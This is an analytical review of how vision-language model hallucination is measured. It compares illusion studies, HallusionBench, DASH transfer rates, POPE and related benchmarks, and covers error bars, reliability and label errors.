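When Watanabe asked what was actually true, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. The illusion answers returned when Watanabe asked how the picture looked, even after stating the truth. Sonnet then gave them 87% of the time with reasoning and 89% without. Naming the illusion made no difference. Only a warning not to be fooled reduced illusion answers to questions about appearance.

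A high share of illusion answers doesn't prove that the inducers caused them. A model might always answer "top", or choose a line because "Which line looks longer?" seems to require one. For questions with two sides, Watanabe therefore uses a measure called D:

D = answers naming the illusion side / answers naming either side

The calculation of D includes both normal and reversed pictures. A model that always answers "top" gets 0.5, because the top line is the illusion side in only half of them. Sonnet with reasoning had a D of 0.85 after Watanabe told it the truth, so its choices usually followed the inducers. Haiku without reasoning had a D of 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from a fixed preference.

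For yes/no questions, such as whether lines look bent, Watanabe subtracts the share of illusion answers on the controls from the share on the illusions. A positive difference suggests that the inducers affect the answers. Using these measures, Watanabe found clear evidence that the picture affected the answers for 16 of the 25 illusions in Sonnet with reasoning, even after stating the truth. For Haiku without reasoning, the number was only six.

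For five figures, however, the models gave the illusion answer to the controls too: the Fraser spiral, the Kanizsa triangle, the Pinna–Brelstaff rings, the Ouchi pattern and, in Haiku's case, the rotating snakes. The Fraser spiral is a set of circles that looks like a spiral. The models called it a spiral even after Watanabe had removed the twisted pattern that creates the effect. They also reported a triangle in Kanizsa pictures whose parts no longer suggested one.

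In these cases, the models probably recognised the figure and gave its usual answer. The controls can't rule out an additional effect of the inducers, because a model that gives the illusion answer to every control can't give it more often when the inducers are present. For the rotating snakes, the reported direction of rotation helps show whether an answer depends on the pattern. Sonnet said that the controls moved too, but on the neutral question with reasoning, 99% of its answers named the direction predicted from the pattern. Haiku chose the same direction regardless of the pattern.

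Even an answer that follows the inducers may involve memory. A model could detect which way the arrowheads point and apply a rule learned from text, that the line with outward-pointing tails looks longer. It would then be using the picture without having anything like the human illusion. Watanabe acknowledges that the experiment can't separate a human-like bias from learned descriptions of how such figures look. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and both models came from Anthropic.

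### Why do the studies seem to disagree?

GPT-5 almost always failed on VI-Probe's altered illusions, while Sonnet 5.5 almost never gave the illusion answer when Watanabe asked for the truth. Models had to do different things in the two tests, so these results don't show that newer models have solved the problem.

| Study | How the illusion pictures changed | What the questions asked | How answers scored |
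| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ullman | The trick disappeared, for example because one line really was longer | Mostly what was true | Resemblance to a human answer |
| Shinozaki and colleagues | The apparent difference became real | What was true and how it looked, separately | Both answers right |
| Sun and colleagues | A real difference of varying strength | What was true, in opposite wordings | Both opposite answers right |
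| Watanabe | The inducers switched sides or took another form, but the truth stayed the same | How it looked in seven forms, what was true in one | Share and direction of illusion answers |

In Watanabe's illusion pictures, the lines are always equal. A model that remembers that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal will answer the factual question correctly without comparing them, as GPT-5 did on VI-Probe's originals. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in controls without inducers, where Sonnet detected them at least 99% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show whether Sonnet would still report such differences in a picture that looks like a famous illusion.

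The studies are compatible if models often recognise an illusion and have learned both that its lines are equal and that one looks longer. They would give the first answer when asked what is true and the second when asked how it looks. They would then fail when an edit has made the lines unequal, which is the case HallusionBench tests. But this can't be the whole explanation, because several models also had difficulty with the altered controls, which contained no illusion to recognise.

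### What does an unchanged answer reveal?

If a model answers a question about an image correctly, then repeats that answer after the image has been edited to make it wrong, HallusionBench's decision tree labels the failure a language hallucination. GPT-4V did this with the Chubb illusion, in which patches of the same shade look different against different backgrounds.

The later studies support part of that diagnosis. The failure appeared again in new drawings, with other illusions and in later models, so it wasn't limited to HallusionBench's pictures or to GPT-4V. GPT-5's results also make memory a likely cause of at least one of these failures.

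VI-Probe's results don't support diagnosing every unchanged answer as a language hallucination. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 23.93% of the altered illusions right and 19.14% of the altered controls, which lack the illusion's inducers. Since it did slightly worse on the controls, there is no sign that recognising an illusion caused its failures. HallusionBench's rule would still label many of these failures language hallucinations, because the model often got the original right and then failed to change its answer.

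Even for GPT-5, the rule probably attributes too many failures to memory of the illusion. The model failed on about 96% of the altered illusions and 48% of the altered controls. If the visual comparison was equally difficult in both, about half of its failures on the altered illusions might have happened without the inducers.

The picture itself can trigger the expected answer, as with CounterCount's altered animals, so the word "language" is misleading here too. Words can still strengthen the effect, as Ullman found by calling the pictures illusions.

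HallusionBench could separate these causes better by adding a control like VI-Probe's to each illusion, with the same edit but no inducers.

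## Do failures carry over to other models and ordinary images?

The illusion studies tested several models on new drawings, but they didn't measure the transfer rate, which is the share of pictures fooling one model that also fool another. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) measured it on hundreds of thousands of pictures from the web. Nobody made these pictures to test models, so the results bear on hand-crafted benchmarks only indirectly. They are still the best evidence on whether failures found with one model are specific to that model.

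### How DASH finds failures

DASH asks a model questions such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and looks for pictures where it says "yes" although the object is absent. The search covered 380 kinds of object and three target models: PaliGemma, a small model from Google, and two versions of the open model LLaVA-NeXT, one built on the language model Vicuna and the other on Mistral. For each object, the search works as follows:

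1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that often go with the object but don't contain it. For a hummingbird, one might be a garden full of red flowers.
2. In one version of the search, these descriptions serve as the queries. In the other, an image generator turns them into pictures, and a program adjusts the generator's input to make the pictures more misleading.
3. For each query, the program retrieves 20 similar pictures from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It discards any picture in which an object detector gives the object a confidence above 10%, and keeps the rest only if the target model says "yes".
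4. For each picture that remains, it retrieves 50 more that look similar, leaves out near-duplicates and repeats the checks. This shows whether the failure was a one-off.
5. It groups similar pictures into clusters.

When the program adjusts the generator's input, it tries to minimise this quantity:

loss = −log P(model answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to say "yes" and as the detector becomes less confident that the object is there. Without the detector, the program could lower the loss by drawing the object. One query for "leopard" began as cracks in a rock and ended as a picture of beads. The search then found real photographs of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard.

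Across the three models, the search found more than 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images. Some failures have an obvious explanation. For example, PaliGemma mistook a mountainside for a ptarmigan, a bird that lives in such places. Other failures have no obvious explanation, as when the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench.

Most of the failures persisted when the question was reworded. When Augustin and colleagues tried 11 versions of the question, the Vicuna model still answered "yes" for 82% of its pictures on average and the Mistral model for 79%. PaliGemma averaged 72%, but only 31% for "Is [object] in the image?", the wording used in its training.

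The web pictures are ordinary in that nobody edited them to fool a model, but the questions are odd, since few people would look at beads and ask about a leopard. DASH also searched for failures instead of sampling pictures at random, so its 950,000 images show that many such failures exist, but not how often a user would encounter one.

### How often do the same pictures fool other models?

Augustin and colleagues showed the pictures to other models and counted how often those models also said "yes". The table gives each model's average transfer rate, along with how often it said "yes" to pictures that did contain the object. For each of the three target models, the average leaves out the pictures found with that model.

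| Model | Language model | Image encoder | Transfer rate | "Yes" when the object is present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prismatic (CLIP) | Vicuna | CLIP | 60% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | Vicuna | CLIP | 56% | 87% |
| Prismatic (SigLIP) | Vicuna | SigLIP | 43% | 77% |
| PaliGemma | Gemma | SigLIP | 35% | 81% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | Mistral | CLIP | 31% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | Llama 3.0 | CLIP | 31% | 81% |
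| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-7B | its own | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Qwen2-72B | its own | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL | Llama 3.1 | its own | 11% | 80% |

The failures DASH found by searching with one model also occur in other models, but at very different rates. A picture that fooled one of the three target models had a better than even chance of fooling the CLIP version of Prismatic, an open research model, and about a one-in-nine chance of fooling Llama 3.2-VL.

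The 11% may also be too high, because some of the pictures do contain the object. People checked a sample of the pictures found by adjusting images to fool PaliGemma, and found the object in 5.2% of them; another 7.8% were ambiguous. Llama 3.2-VL answered "yes" to 10% of the pictures in that group. If it recognised the object in the mislabelled pictures at a rate in line with its 80% in the table, about 4 of those 10 percentage points would be correct answers. Mislabelling matters much less for a model with a transfer rate of 60%.

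The study doesn't report how often each model says "yes" to random pictures without the object, which would be a useful baseline. On POPE, the benchmark of ordinary photographs, three other open models wrongly said "yes" to 3 to 5% of questions about absent objects. The higher transfer rates are far above that, so the models must share many weaknesses, though the evidence is weaker for Llama 3.2-VL.

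### What makes a model easier to fool?

The transfer rate evidently depends on both the language model and the image encoder. The three versions of LLaVA-NeXT differ only in their language model. On the pictures that text queries found for PaliGemma, their transfer rates were 49% with Vicuna, 31% with Mistral and 26% with Llama. The two Prismatic models share a language model but have different image encoders, and their average rates were 60% with CLIP and 43% with SigLIP. Making the language model ten times larger barely helped, as the two Qwen2-VL models had rates of 19% and 18%.

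Some of these differences come from yes bias. The correct answer to every question in the transfer test is "no", so a model that always answered "yes" would have a transfer rate of 100% without sharing any particular weakness with the target. When the object was present, the Vicuna version answered "yes" most often of the three LLaVA-NeXT versions, and the SigLIP version of Prismatic answered "yes" less often than the CLIP version. The transfer rates differ in the same direction.

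This tendency can't fully explain the differences in transfer rate, though. Qwen2-VL said "yes" slightly more often than the CLIP version of Prismatic when the object was present (85% against 83%), but its transfer rate was less than a third as high because it was better at telling whether the object was there.

Related language models often make the same mistakes on text, but DASH gives little sign that failures transfer best between vision-language models with parts in common. Pictures found for PaliGemma, which has a SigLIP encoder, fooled the CLIP version of Prismatic more often than the SigLIP version. Both Prismatic models use Vicuna, but pictures found for the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT fooled them slightly more often than those found for the Vicuna version.

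Pictures that fooled the Mistral version transferred better than those that fooled PaliGemma or the Vicuna version, for every model that saw all three sets. The Mistral version was also the hardest target to fool, with about 212,000 such pictures found, compared with 321,000 for PaliGemma and 414,000 for the Vicuna version. Pictures that fool a stronger model are probably harder in general. If the same is true of hand-crafted cases, Bingo's collection of GPT-4V failures should transfer fairly well to models of the same period, because GPT-4V was one of the strongest. The low scores of LLaVA-1.5 and Bard on Bingo's altered pictures are consistent with this.

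DASH's transfer rates make it plausible that models share failures on HallusionBench too, but we can't use them to estimate how often. DASH kept only pictures that fooled a target model, and the HallusionBench paper doesn't describe filtering its cases this way. DASH also tests only whether a model can tell if an object is present, and a model could be good at that but bad at reading altered charts.

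### Why do models do so much worse on DASH-B than on POPE?

Augustin and colleagues turned some of the pictures into a benchmark called DASH-B. It has 1,341 pictures that lack the object in question, covering 70 kinds of object, and roughly as many that contain it. These are the shares of absent objects that four models correctly denied:

| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 97.3% | 40.9% |
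| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% | 76.7% |

The three open models averaged 96.0% on POPE and 48.6% on DASH-B. Augustin and colleagues conclude that POPE is too easy to reveal how often models still hallucinate objects. POPE covers only 80 common kinds of object, and DASH generally found more failures for rare kinds. Mistakes in POPE's labels also affect its scores. Of the 137 "yes" answers from PaliGemma that were marked wrong, 25.5% were about objects that were present and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

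But DASH-B's pictures without the object were selected because they fool models, so the 47-point gap doesn't measure how much harder real pictures are than POPE's. Each had already fooled at least one of the three target models, and the researchers kept only those that also fooled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people then checked that the object was absent. The 48.6% therefore means that pictures that had fooled at least three models also fooled a new one about half the time.

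This selection also makes DASH-B useless for ranking the models used to build it. Llama 3.2-VL had the lowest transfer rate, yet it would get every question about an absent object wrong, because the benchmark includes only those it failed. The researchers therefore leave it and Qwen2-VL-72B out of the results.

POPE was a poor guide to DASH-B even among models that played no part in building DASH-B. For the 14 open models in this group, the rank correlation between published accuracies on the two tests is about 0.47, where 1 means the tests put models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Including GPT-4o-mini lowers the correlation to about 0.19, because that model came last on POPE and first on DASH-B. Its POPE result is doubtful, as it gave valid answers for only 77.5% of the images. Most of the open models also scored within about three points of each other on POPE,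 so their order there is partly chance.

### Does changing the question change the ranking?

A distractor is the false thing that a question asks about, such as the absent keyboard. *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of choosing distractors for ordinary photographs. One is POPE's adversarial method, which relies on objects that often appear together. Others pick absent objects whose names are similar in meaning to those of objects in the picture, or absent objects that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rates as the best fit for the picture. Another type of distractor combines a real object with a false description, such as a parked car described as moving.

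They measured precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct. On photographs from COCO, all six models did worse on false descriptions than on POPE's distractors:

| Model | POPE's distractors | False descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 93.98% | 81.35% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 93.11% | 76.00% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 90.52% | 67.93% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 90.04% | 66.51% |
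| InternVL2.5 8B | 89.76% | 80.72% |
| InternVL3 8B | 88.08% | 75.35% |

The drops range from 9.0 to 23.5 points, and the models' ranking also changed. InternVL2.5 rose from fifth to second, and the rank correlation between the columns is only about 0.37. When the researchers kept the false descriptions but used photographs from Visual Genome, another annotated collection, the ranking stayed much closer to the one on COCO, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. Six models are too few for precise correlations, but the kind of question seems to have mattered more than the source of the photographs.

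The most dramatic result may partly reflect the number of questions asked. On a third collection, Objects365, LLaVA-NeXT's precision was 81.94% with POPE's type of distractor but 54.53% when Xie and colleagues combined three ways of choosing absent objects. The combined test probably asked about up to 18 absent objects per picture instead of six, with the same six present ones. The extra questions give a model more chances to say "yes" wrongly, so its precision would fall even if the questions were no harder.

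Comparing yes/no questions with free-form descriptions shows an even larger effect. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models to describe 5,000 COCO photographs in detail. They then used small language models to identify which of 80 kinds of object were in the picture according to each description. The main score combines the share of these reported objects that were really there with the share of objects in the picture that the description mentioned, and gives more weight to the former.

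The rank correlation between THRONE's score and POPE's was 0.2. It rose to 0.4 when the researchers expanded POPE to include questions about all 80 kinds of object for every photograph. So a model's yes/no score was a poor guide to how well it described the same ordinary pictures. THRONE's score also penalises descriptions that leave out objects, which yes/no questions don't test, so hallucination isn't the only possible reason the rankings differ.

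Kaul and colleagues then had the models describe photographs from Objects365 as well. With one outlier excluded, the models ranked almost the same as on COCO, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation calculated from the published main scores for all 11 models is about 0.70, mainly because LLaVA-1.5 ranked ninth on COCO but second on Objects365. HaloQuest's near-perfect correlation between generated images and photographs fits the same pattern, since both came with the same kinds of question.

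A model's descriptions can contradict its own yes/no answers. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 describes a clock on a wall where there is none, but correctly answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains a clock. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) measured this with 500 of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. When asked about the objects it had mentioned, the model denied about 10% of them, and the denials were usually more accurate than the descriptions. This is less consistent than the near-perfect agreement that Li and colleagues found for InstructBLIP. Yes/no benchmarks, including HallusionBench, may therefore underestimate how much a model invents when it writes freely.

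### Do models that do well on easy questions also do well on hard ones?

In the earlier example, a benchmark of corner cases was misleading because model A did better on ordinary cases and model B on corner cases. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIOH, which allows a rough check for this pattern in real models. Each of its 3,484 multiple-choice questions is about several photographs, such as which one contains a zebra. The questions cover whether objects are present, how many there are, their attributes and their positions.

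MIOH has easy questions, hard questions about small or partly hidden objects, and misleading questions about absent objects that would fit the scene, such as a frying pan in a kitchen. When asked whether objects were present, the 29 models averaged 62.4% on easy questions and 51.9% on misleading ones.

The correlation between these two scores is about 0.68, and the same seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the seven highest scores on both. Models that did well on easy questions therefore usually did well on misleading ones too, but there were clear exceptions:

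| Model | Easy | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 78.0% | 23.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 59.0% | 71.0% |

Ovis2.5-9B and InternVL3.5-4B behaved much like models A and B. A benchmark with only misleading questions would rank most of these models sensibly, but it would badly misrank this pair for anyone who mainly asks easy questions.

Min and colleagues instead describe a trade-off in which open models with higher accuracy on easy questions are often more vulnerable to hard ones. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, did well on easy questions but lost 27.2% under the harder conditions. But a model that starts near chance can't fall much further, so a large drop is partly the result of high initial accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B still correctly answered 75.5% of the misleading questions about whether objects were present, well above the average.

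Adding pictures lowered accuracy more than misleading questions did. With eight pictures, average accuracy at judging whether an object was present fell to 30.0%, and GPT-5's fell to 55.3%. To find out why, the researchers asked models whether an object was in any of several pictures, then asked about each picture separately and combined the answers. All the models they compared did better with separate questions, so some of the failures must have come from handling several pictures together, not from failing to recognise the object. A benchmark that shows one picture at a time, hand-crafted or not, would miss these failures.

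### Does HallusionBench agree with other hallucination tests?

No published study appears to directly correlate models' HallusionBench scores with their scores on POPE or DASH-B, or with how often they hallucinate in free-form answers. The available evidence is indirect.

*PairBench* (2025), which tests how well models judge the similarity of images, reports a rank correlation of 0.75 between its main score and the HallusionBench score across 23 models. Its questions aren't about hallucination, so the most likely explanation is that generally stronger models do better on both. A similar correlation between HallusionBench and another hallucination test would therefore be weak evidence that the two tests detect the same failures.

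Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, tried to replace 43 benchmarks with a smaller set that would rank 30 models the same way. They sorted the benchmarks into 18 categories and found that five categories, including hallucination, gave almost the same order as all 18, with a rank correlation of 0.988. On a public leaderboard, even five benchmarks chosen at random preserved the order of models reasonably well. Scores on different abilities therefore tend to rise together, which supports the explanation that much of the agreement comes from general ability.

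Low agreement between two hallucination tests would also be hard to interpret, because it can have more than one cause. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found only modest correlations among four benchmarks of mathematics with images. When they removed general questions that had little to do with mathematics from one benchmark, its results agreed better with the others. HallusionBench combines illusions, charts, maps and video frames, so its results could differ from POPE's because it also tests chart reading, even if both benchmarks detect the same reliance on expectation.

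Zhang and colleagues found that scores on different skills within one benchmark agreed more closely among the 50 weakest models than among the 50 strongest. A correlation calculated mainly from weak models may therefore overstate how well one test predicts another for the strong models that people are likely to use.

A better test would check whether, among models of similar general ability, those that fail more of HallusionBench's question pairs also hallucinate more when describing randomly chosen photographs. Public leaderboards already list HallusionBench scores for many models, so most of the new work would be collecting and checking the descriptions.

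## How precise and reliable are the scores?

GPT-4V's best-known score on HallusionBench, 31.42%, means that it got 143 of 455 question pairs right. On another 455 pairs of the same kind, it would probably have scored a little higher or lower by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for the size of this effect:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

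Here p is the share of items a model gets right and n is the number of items. These are the results for GPT-4V under human grading, with a hypothetical model for comparison:

| Score | Items | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V, question pairs: 31.42% | 455 | ±4.3 points |
| GPT-4V, figures: 44.22% | 346 | ±5.2 points |
| GPT-4V, single questions: 67.58% | 1,129 | ±2.7 points |
| Hypothetical model, classic illusions: 50% | 72 | ±11.5 points |

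The last row covers the 72 distinct questions about classic illusions. A model that got half of them right could plausibly have an underlying accuracy anywhere from 38% to 62%, so small differences between models on these questions mean very little. Halving the width of this range would take four times as many questions.

*Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) warns against using this kind of formula for small tests. The formula is least reliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model got none of the 72 questions right, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the model could never get one right. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, would run from 0% to about 5%. For scores near 50%, the two methods give similar intervals.

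### Why several questions per image widen the intervals

The simple formula treats every item as independent, but HallusionBench's 1,129 questions share 346 images, an average of 3.26 per image. The images are 165 originals and their edited versions, so the 455 question pairs fall into 165 groups of about 2.8. If a model misreads a map, it will probably get several questions about that map wrong, and the later errors add little new information.

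Miller's correction for this adds up how strongly the scores within each group vary together. If all the groups were the same size, it would simplify to:

clustered standard error = standard error × √(1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of pairs in a group and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 2.76, GPT-4V's interval would stay at ±4.3 points if r were 0, and grow to ±5.3 if r were 0.3 and ±7.1 if r were 1. Guan and colleagues don't report r. In Miller's data, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on a reading test with about three questions per passage, and by 3.05 on one with about 16. HallusionBench's groups are closer in size to the first.

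Models can also answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this source of error. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking twice cuts the score's variance by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

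### Which differences between models are real?

Two models usually answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends comparing them question by question, which gives a smaller standard error for the difference:

standard error of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r)

Under GPT-4's grading, GPT-4V beat Claude 3 by 7.0 points on question pairs. Before any correction for groups, the interval for that difference is ±5.6 points if the two models' results are uncorrelated and ±4.0 if their correlation is 0.5, so the lead is probably real. BLIP2-T5 led mPLUG-Owl-v2 by 1.3 points, or six pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

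In scores Alibaba Cloud published in 2026, Qwen3.5 led Kimi K2.5 by 1.6 points. If those scores are accuracies on the 951 questions with images, each has a confidence interval of about ±2.9 points, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. Most evaluations are still published without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating them.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imagined set. Experts chose HallusionBench's pictures by hand, so that set could include, at most, other questions the same experts might have written in the same way. The ±4.3 points therefore don't cover hallucination on ordinary photographs, where corner cases make up a different and unknown share. Adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't make it apply to ordinary photographs.

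### Would an equivalent test give the same scores?

Yan and colleagues borrowed four measures of quality from psychological testing and applied them to hallucination benchmarks:

| Measure | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Test-retest reliability | Correlation between models' scores on two runs of the same test with different random seeds |
| Parallel-forms reliability | Correlation between models' scores on the original questions and on reworded ones |
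| Content validity | Valid items / items checked, where people judge whether each item is clear, has the right answer and tests the intended kind of hallucination |
| Criterion validity | Correlation between the automatic scores and scores from people who check the models' answers against the images |

All three correlations are Pearson correlations, the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. A value of 1 means the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A correlation is not affected by a change that shifts every model's score equally. If every model scored exactly ten points lower on the second run, the test-retest reliability would still be 1.

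The researchers ran the tests on 20 versions of nine open models. HQH is their own benchmark, which they built after measuring the others:

| Benchmark | Format | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPE | Yes/no | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 0.9634 |
| AMBER-d | Yes/no | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 0.9321 |
| AMBER-g | Captions | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 0.6818 |
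| MMHal | Free-form | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 0.7518 |
| GAVIE | Free-form | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 0.7938 |
| HQH | Free-form | 0.9977 | 0.9856 | 0.9556 |

POPE gave almost identical results when the researchers repeated it, but very different ones when they reworded its yes/no questions by negating them and reversing the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%. It answered "yes" to 32.5% of the original questions but only 2.1% of the negated ones. A model that almost always answers "no" scores about 50% on a test where half the correct answers are "no".

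Yan and colleagues attribute the low reliability to models' bias towards answering "yes" or "no". That explanation fits Qwen-VL-7B, but negated questions are also harder to understand. In English, "no" is an ambiguous reply to "Is there no dog in the image?", even from a person. The original and negated questions may therefore not be fully equivalent, and POPE's results would probably change less with a milder rewording than 0.3563 suggests.

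Scores on caption tests could depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When "Describe the image." was changed to "Provide a description of the image.", the average caption from one version of InstructBLIP fell from 105 words to 10, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. The score improved because the model wrote less and so had fewer chances to invent objects, not because it had become better at recognising what was in the image.

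They did not measure HallusionBench, and the models they tested date from around 2023. The benchmark's yes/no format gives it the same weakness in principle, but nobody seems to have measured its parallel-forms reliability.

### Do newer models still depend on the wording?

Recent models still show yes/no bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten frontier models on 20 moral dilemmas, separately varying the position the question proposed, the word that expressed agreement and the order of the options. The form of the question widely affected answers, but the effects differed between models. The dilemmas were text only, so the size of the effect may be different for questions about images.

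*VaPR* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a test with paired images and questions. After a different kind of training, the models answered "no" more often than "yes". Training can thus reverse a model's bias, so a change in a yes/no score may not reflect a change in hallucination.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested the effect of pressure. Their benchmark, Ghost-100, has 800 generated images in which the thing asked about is missing or unreadable, such as a blurred name on a badge, a clock with no legible time or a speaker without a microphone. Each image comes with five prompts, from a mild question to a demand for an answer "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". These are the shares of answers that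 made an unsupported claim:

| Model | Mildest prompt | Strongest prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.62% | 63.75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.12% | 41.75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.38% | 37.62% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.50% | 0.12% |

With 800 images, sampling error is at most about 3.5 points either way, so the three increases are too large to be due to chance. Gemma 4 E4B's rate peaked at 13.50% on the middle prompt, and InternVL2.5-8B's stayed between 14.12% and 14.62% across all five prompts. A ranking based on one prompt would therefore not hold for all five.

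The prompts differ in more than tone, although Jiang and colleagues describe tone as the only thing that changes. For badges and clocks, the mildest prompt asks whether the name or time is clearly visible, while the others ask the model to transcribe it. For missing objects, the fourth prompt tells the model to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain. A model that follows this instruction is using a different rule for when to say yes, and has not necessarily misread the picture. The results are good evidence that instructions matter, but weaker evidence about the effect of tone.

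The answer format can matter as much as the wording. In *VidHalluc* (2025), most models scored at least 20% higher on multiple-choice questions than on yes/no questions about the same actions in the same videos. Two of the wrong multiple-choice options were irrelevant actions, which are easy to rule out. But on CDH-Bench's altered pictures, models scored lower on multiple choice on average, so neither format is easier in general.

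### What control pairs do about guessing

Control pairs reduce the effect of lucky guesses and yes bias on scores, as long as the correct answer changes within the pair. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) used six benchmarks with such pairs for this reason. The two items in each pair differ only slightly in the image or the question, but the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other.

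This protection is incomplete, because a model that can read the original picture but has to guess about the edited one will still get half of those pairs right. HallusionBench's pairs also repeat the same question, so they don't test whether the model would give the same answers if the question were worded differently.

Pair scoring also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the reference answers, because one wrong reference answer makes a correct model fail the whole pair. If 5% of HallusionBench's reference answers were wrong, scattered at random, a perfect model would score 95% per question but only about 88% per pair, since each distinct question averages about 2.5 versions.

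### How many reference answers are wrong?

Many apparent hallucinations on POPE are due to mistakes in the reference answers. Augustin and colleagues checked 137 supposed false claims by PaliGemma and found that about 71 were clear hallucinations, while the rest were mislabelled or ambiguous.

Neuhaus and Hein found that only 1.7% of POPE's "no" reference answers were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The proportion of wrong reference answers is much higher among PaliGemma's errors because an accurate model disagrees with the reference mostly where the reference is wrong. As models improve, wrong reference answers will make up a growing share of their recorded errors.

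Wrong labels can also change rankings. Neuhaus and Hein corrected them, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models using F1. This is POPE's main measure, and it combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects it finds.

| Model | F1 on POPE | Rank | F1 after correction | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
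| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% | 4 | 91.1% | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 87.4% | 14 | 92.9% | 4 |

Most of the mistakes were in questions labelled "yes", so the original test had counted "yes" as correct for objects that weren't there. InternVL2.5-26B said "yes" to 54.0% of the original questions and PaliGemma 2 3B to 41.2%. All 17 models had scored within 4.4 points of each other, so small corrections could easily reorder them.

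Label errors don't always have this effect. *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark about fire and smoke, checked 2,800 of its multiple-choice questions and found errors in 12.9%. Models scored 1.30 to 5.36 points higher on the corrected questions than on the full benchmark, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. The comparison is rough because the checked questions were only part of the benchmark.

There appears to be no published audit of HallusionBench's reference answers. Writing the answers by hand should prevent many of the mistakes that POPE inherited from its photo annotations, but some of HallusionBench's questions don't make clear whether they are about the picture or the world. Guan and colleagues compare models with random answers, but not with people answering the same questions. A high human score would have been some evidence that the reference answers are sound, as it was for ViLP.

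An audit of HallusionBench answers wouldn't take long, since a random sample of 200 would be enough to estimate an error rate of around 5% to within about three points. For *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests questions with false assumptions, people checked a sample of 200 cases and confirmed 95.3% of the labels for objects meant to be present and 99.1% of those for absent objects.

### How much error does a language-model judge add?

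Guan and colleagues had both GPT-4 and people grade the same answers from GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5. They call the difference "negligible", which is fair for accuracy per question but less so for the stricter measures. GPT-4 marked 12 fewer of GPT-4V's question pairs correct than people did, and GPT-4V's figure accuracy was 4.3 points lower under GPT-4's grading. LLaVA-1.5's pair accuracy was slightly too high under GPT-4's grading, at 10.55% instead of 9.45%. GPT-4V's lead on pairs was therefore 18.2 points when GPT-4 graded, compared with 22.0 when people did.

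These are net differences, so GPT-4 and the human graders may have disagreed on more answers than the totals show. GPT-4 graded each answer three times. Averaging those grades reduces random variation, but it won't correct the error if GPT-4 consistently misgrades a certain kind of answer.

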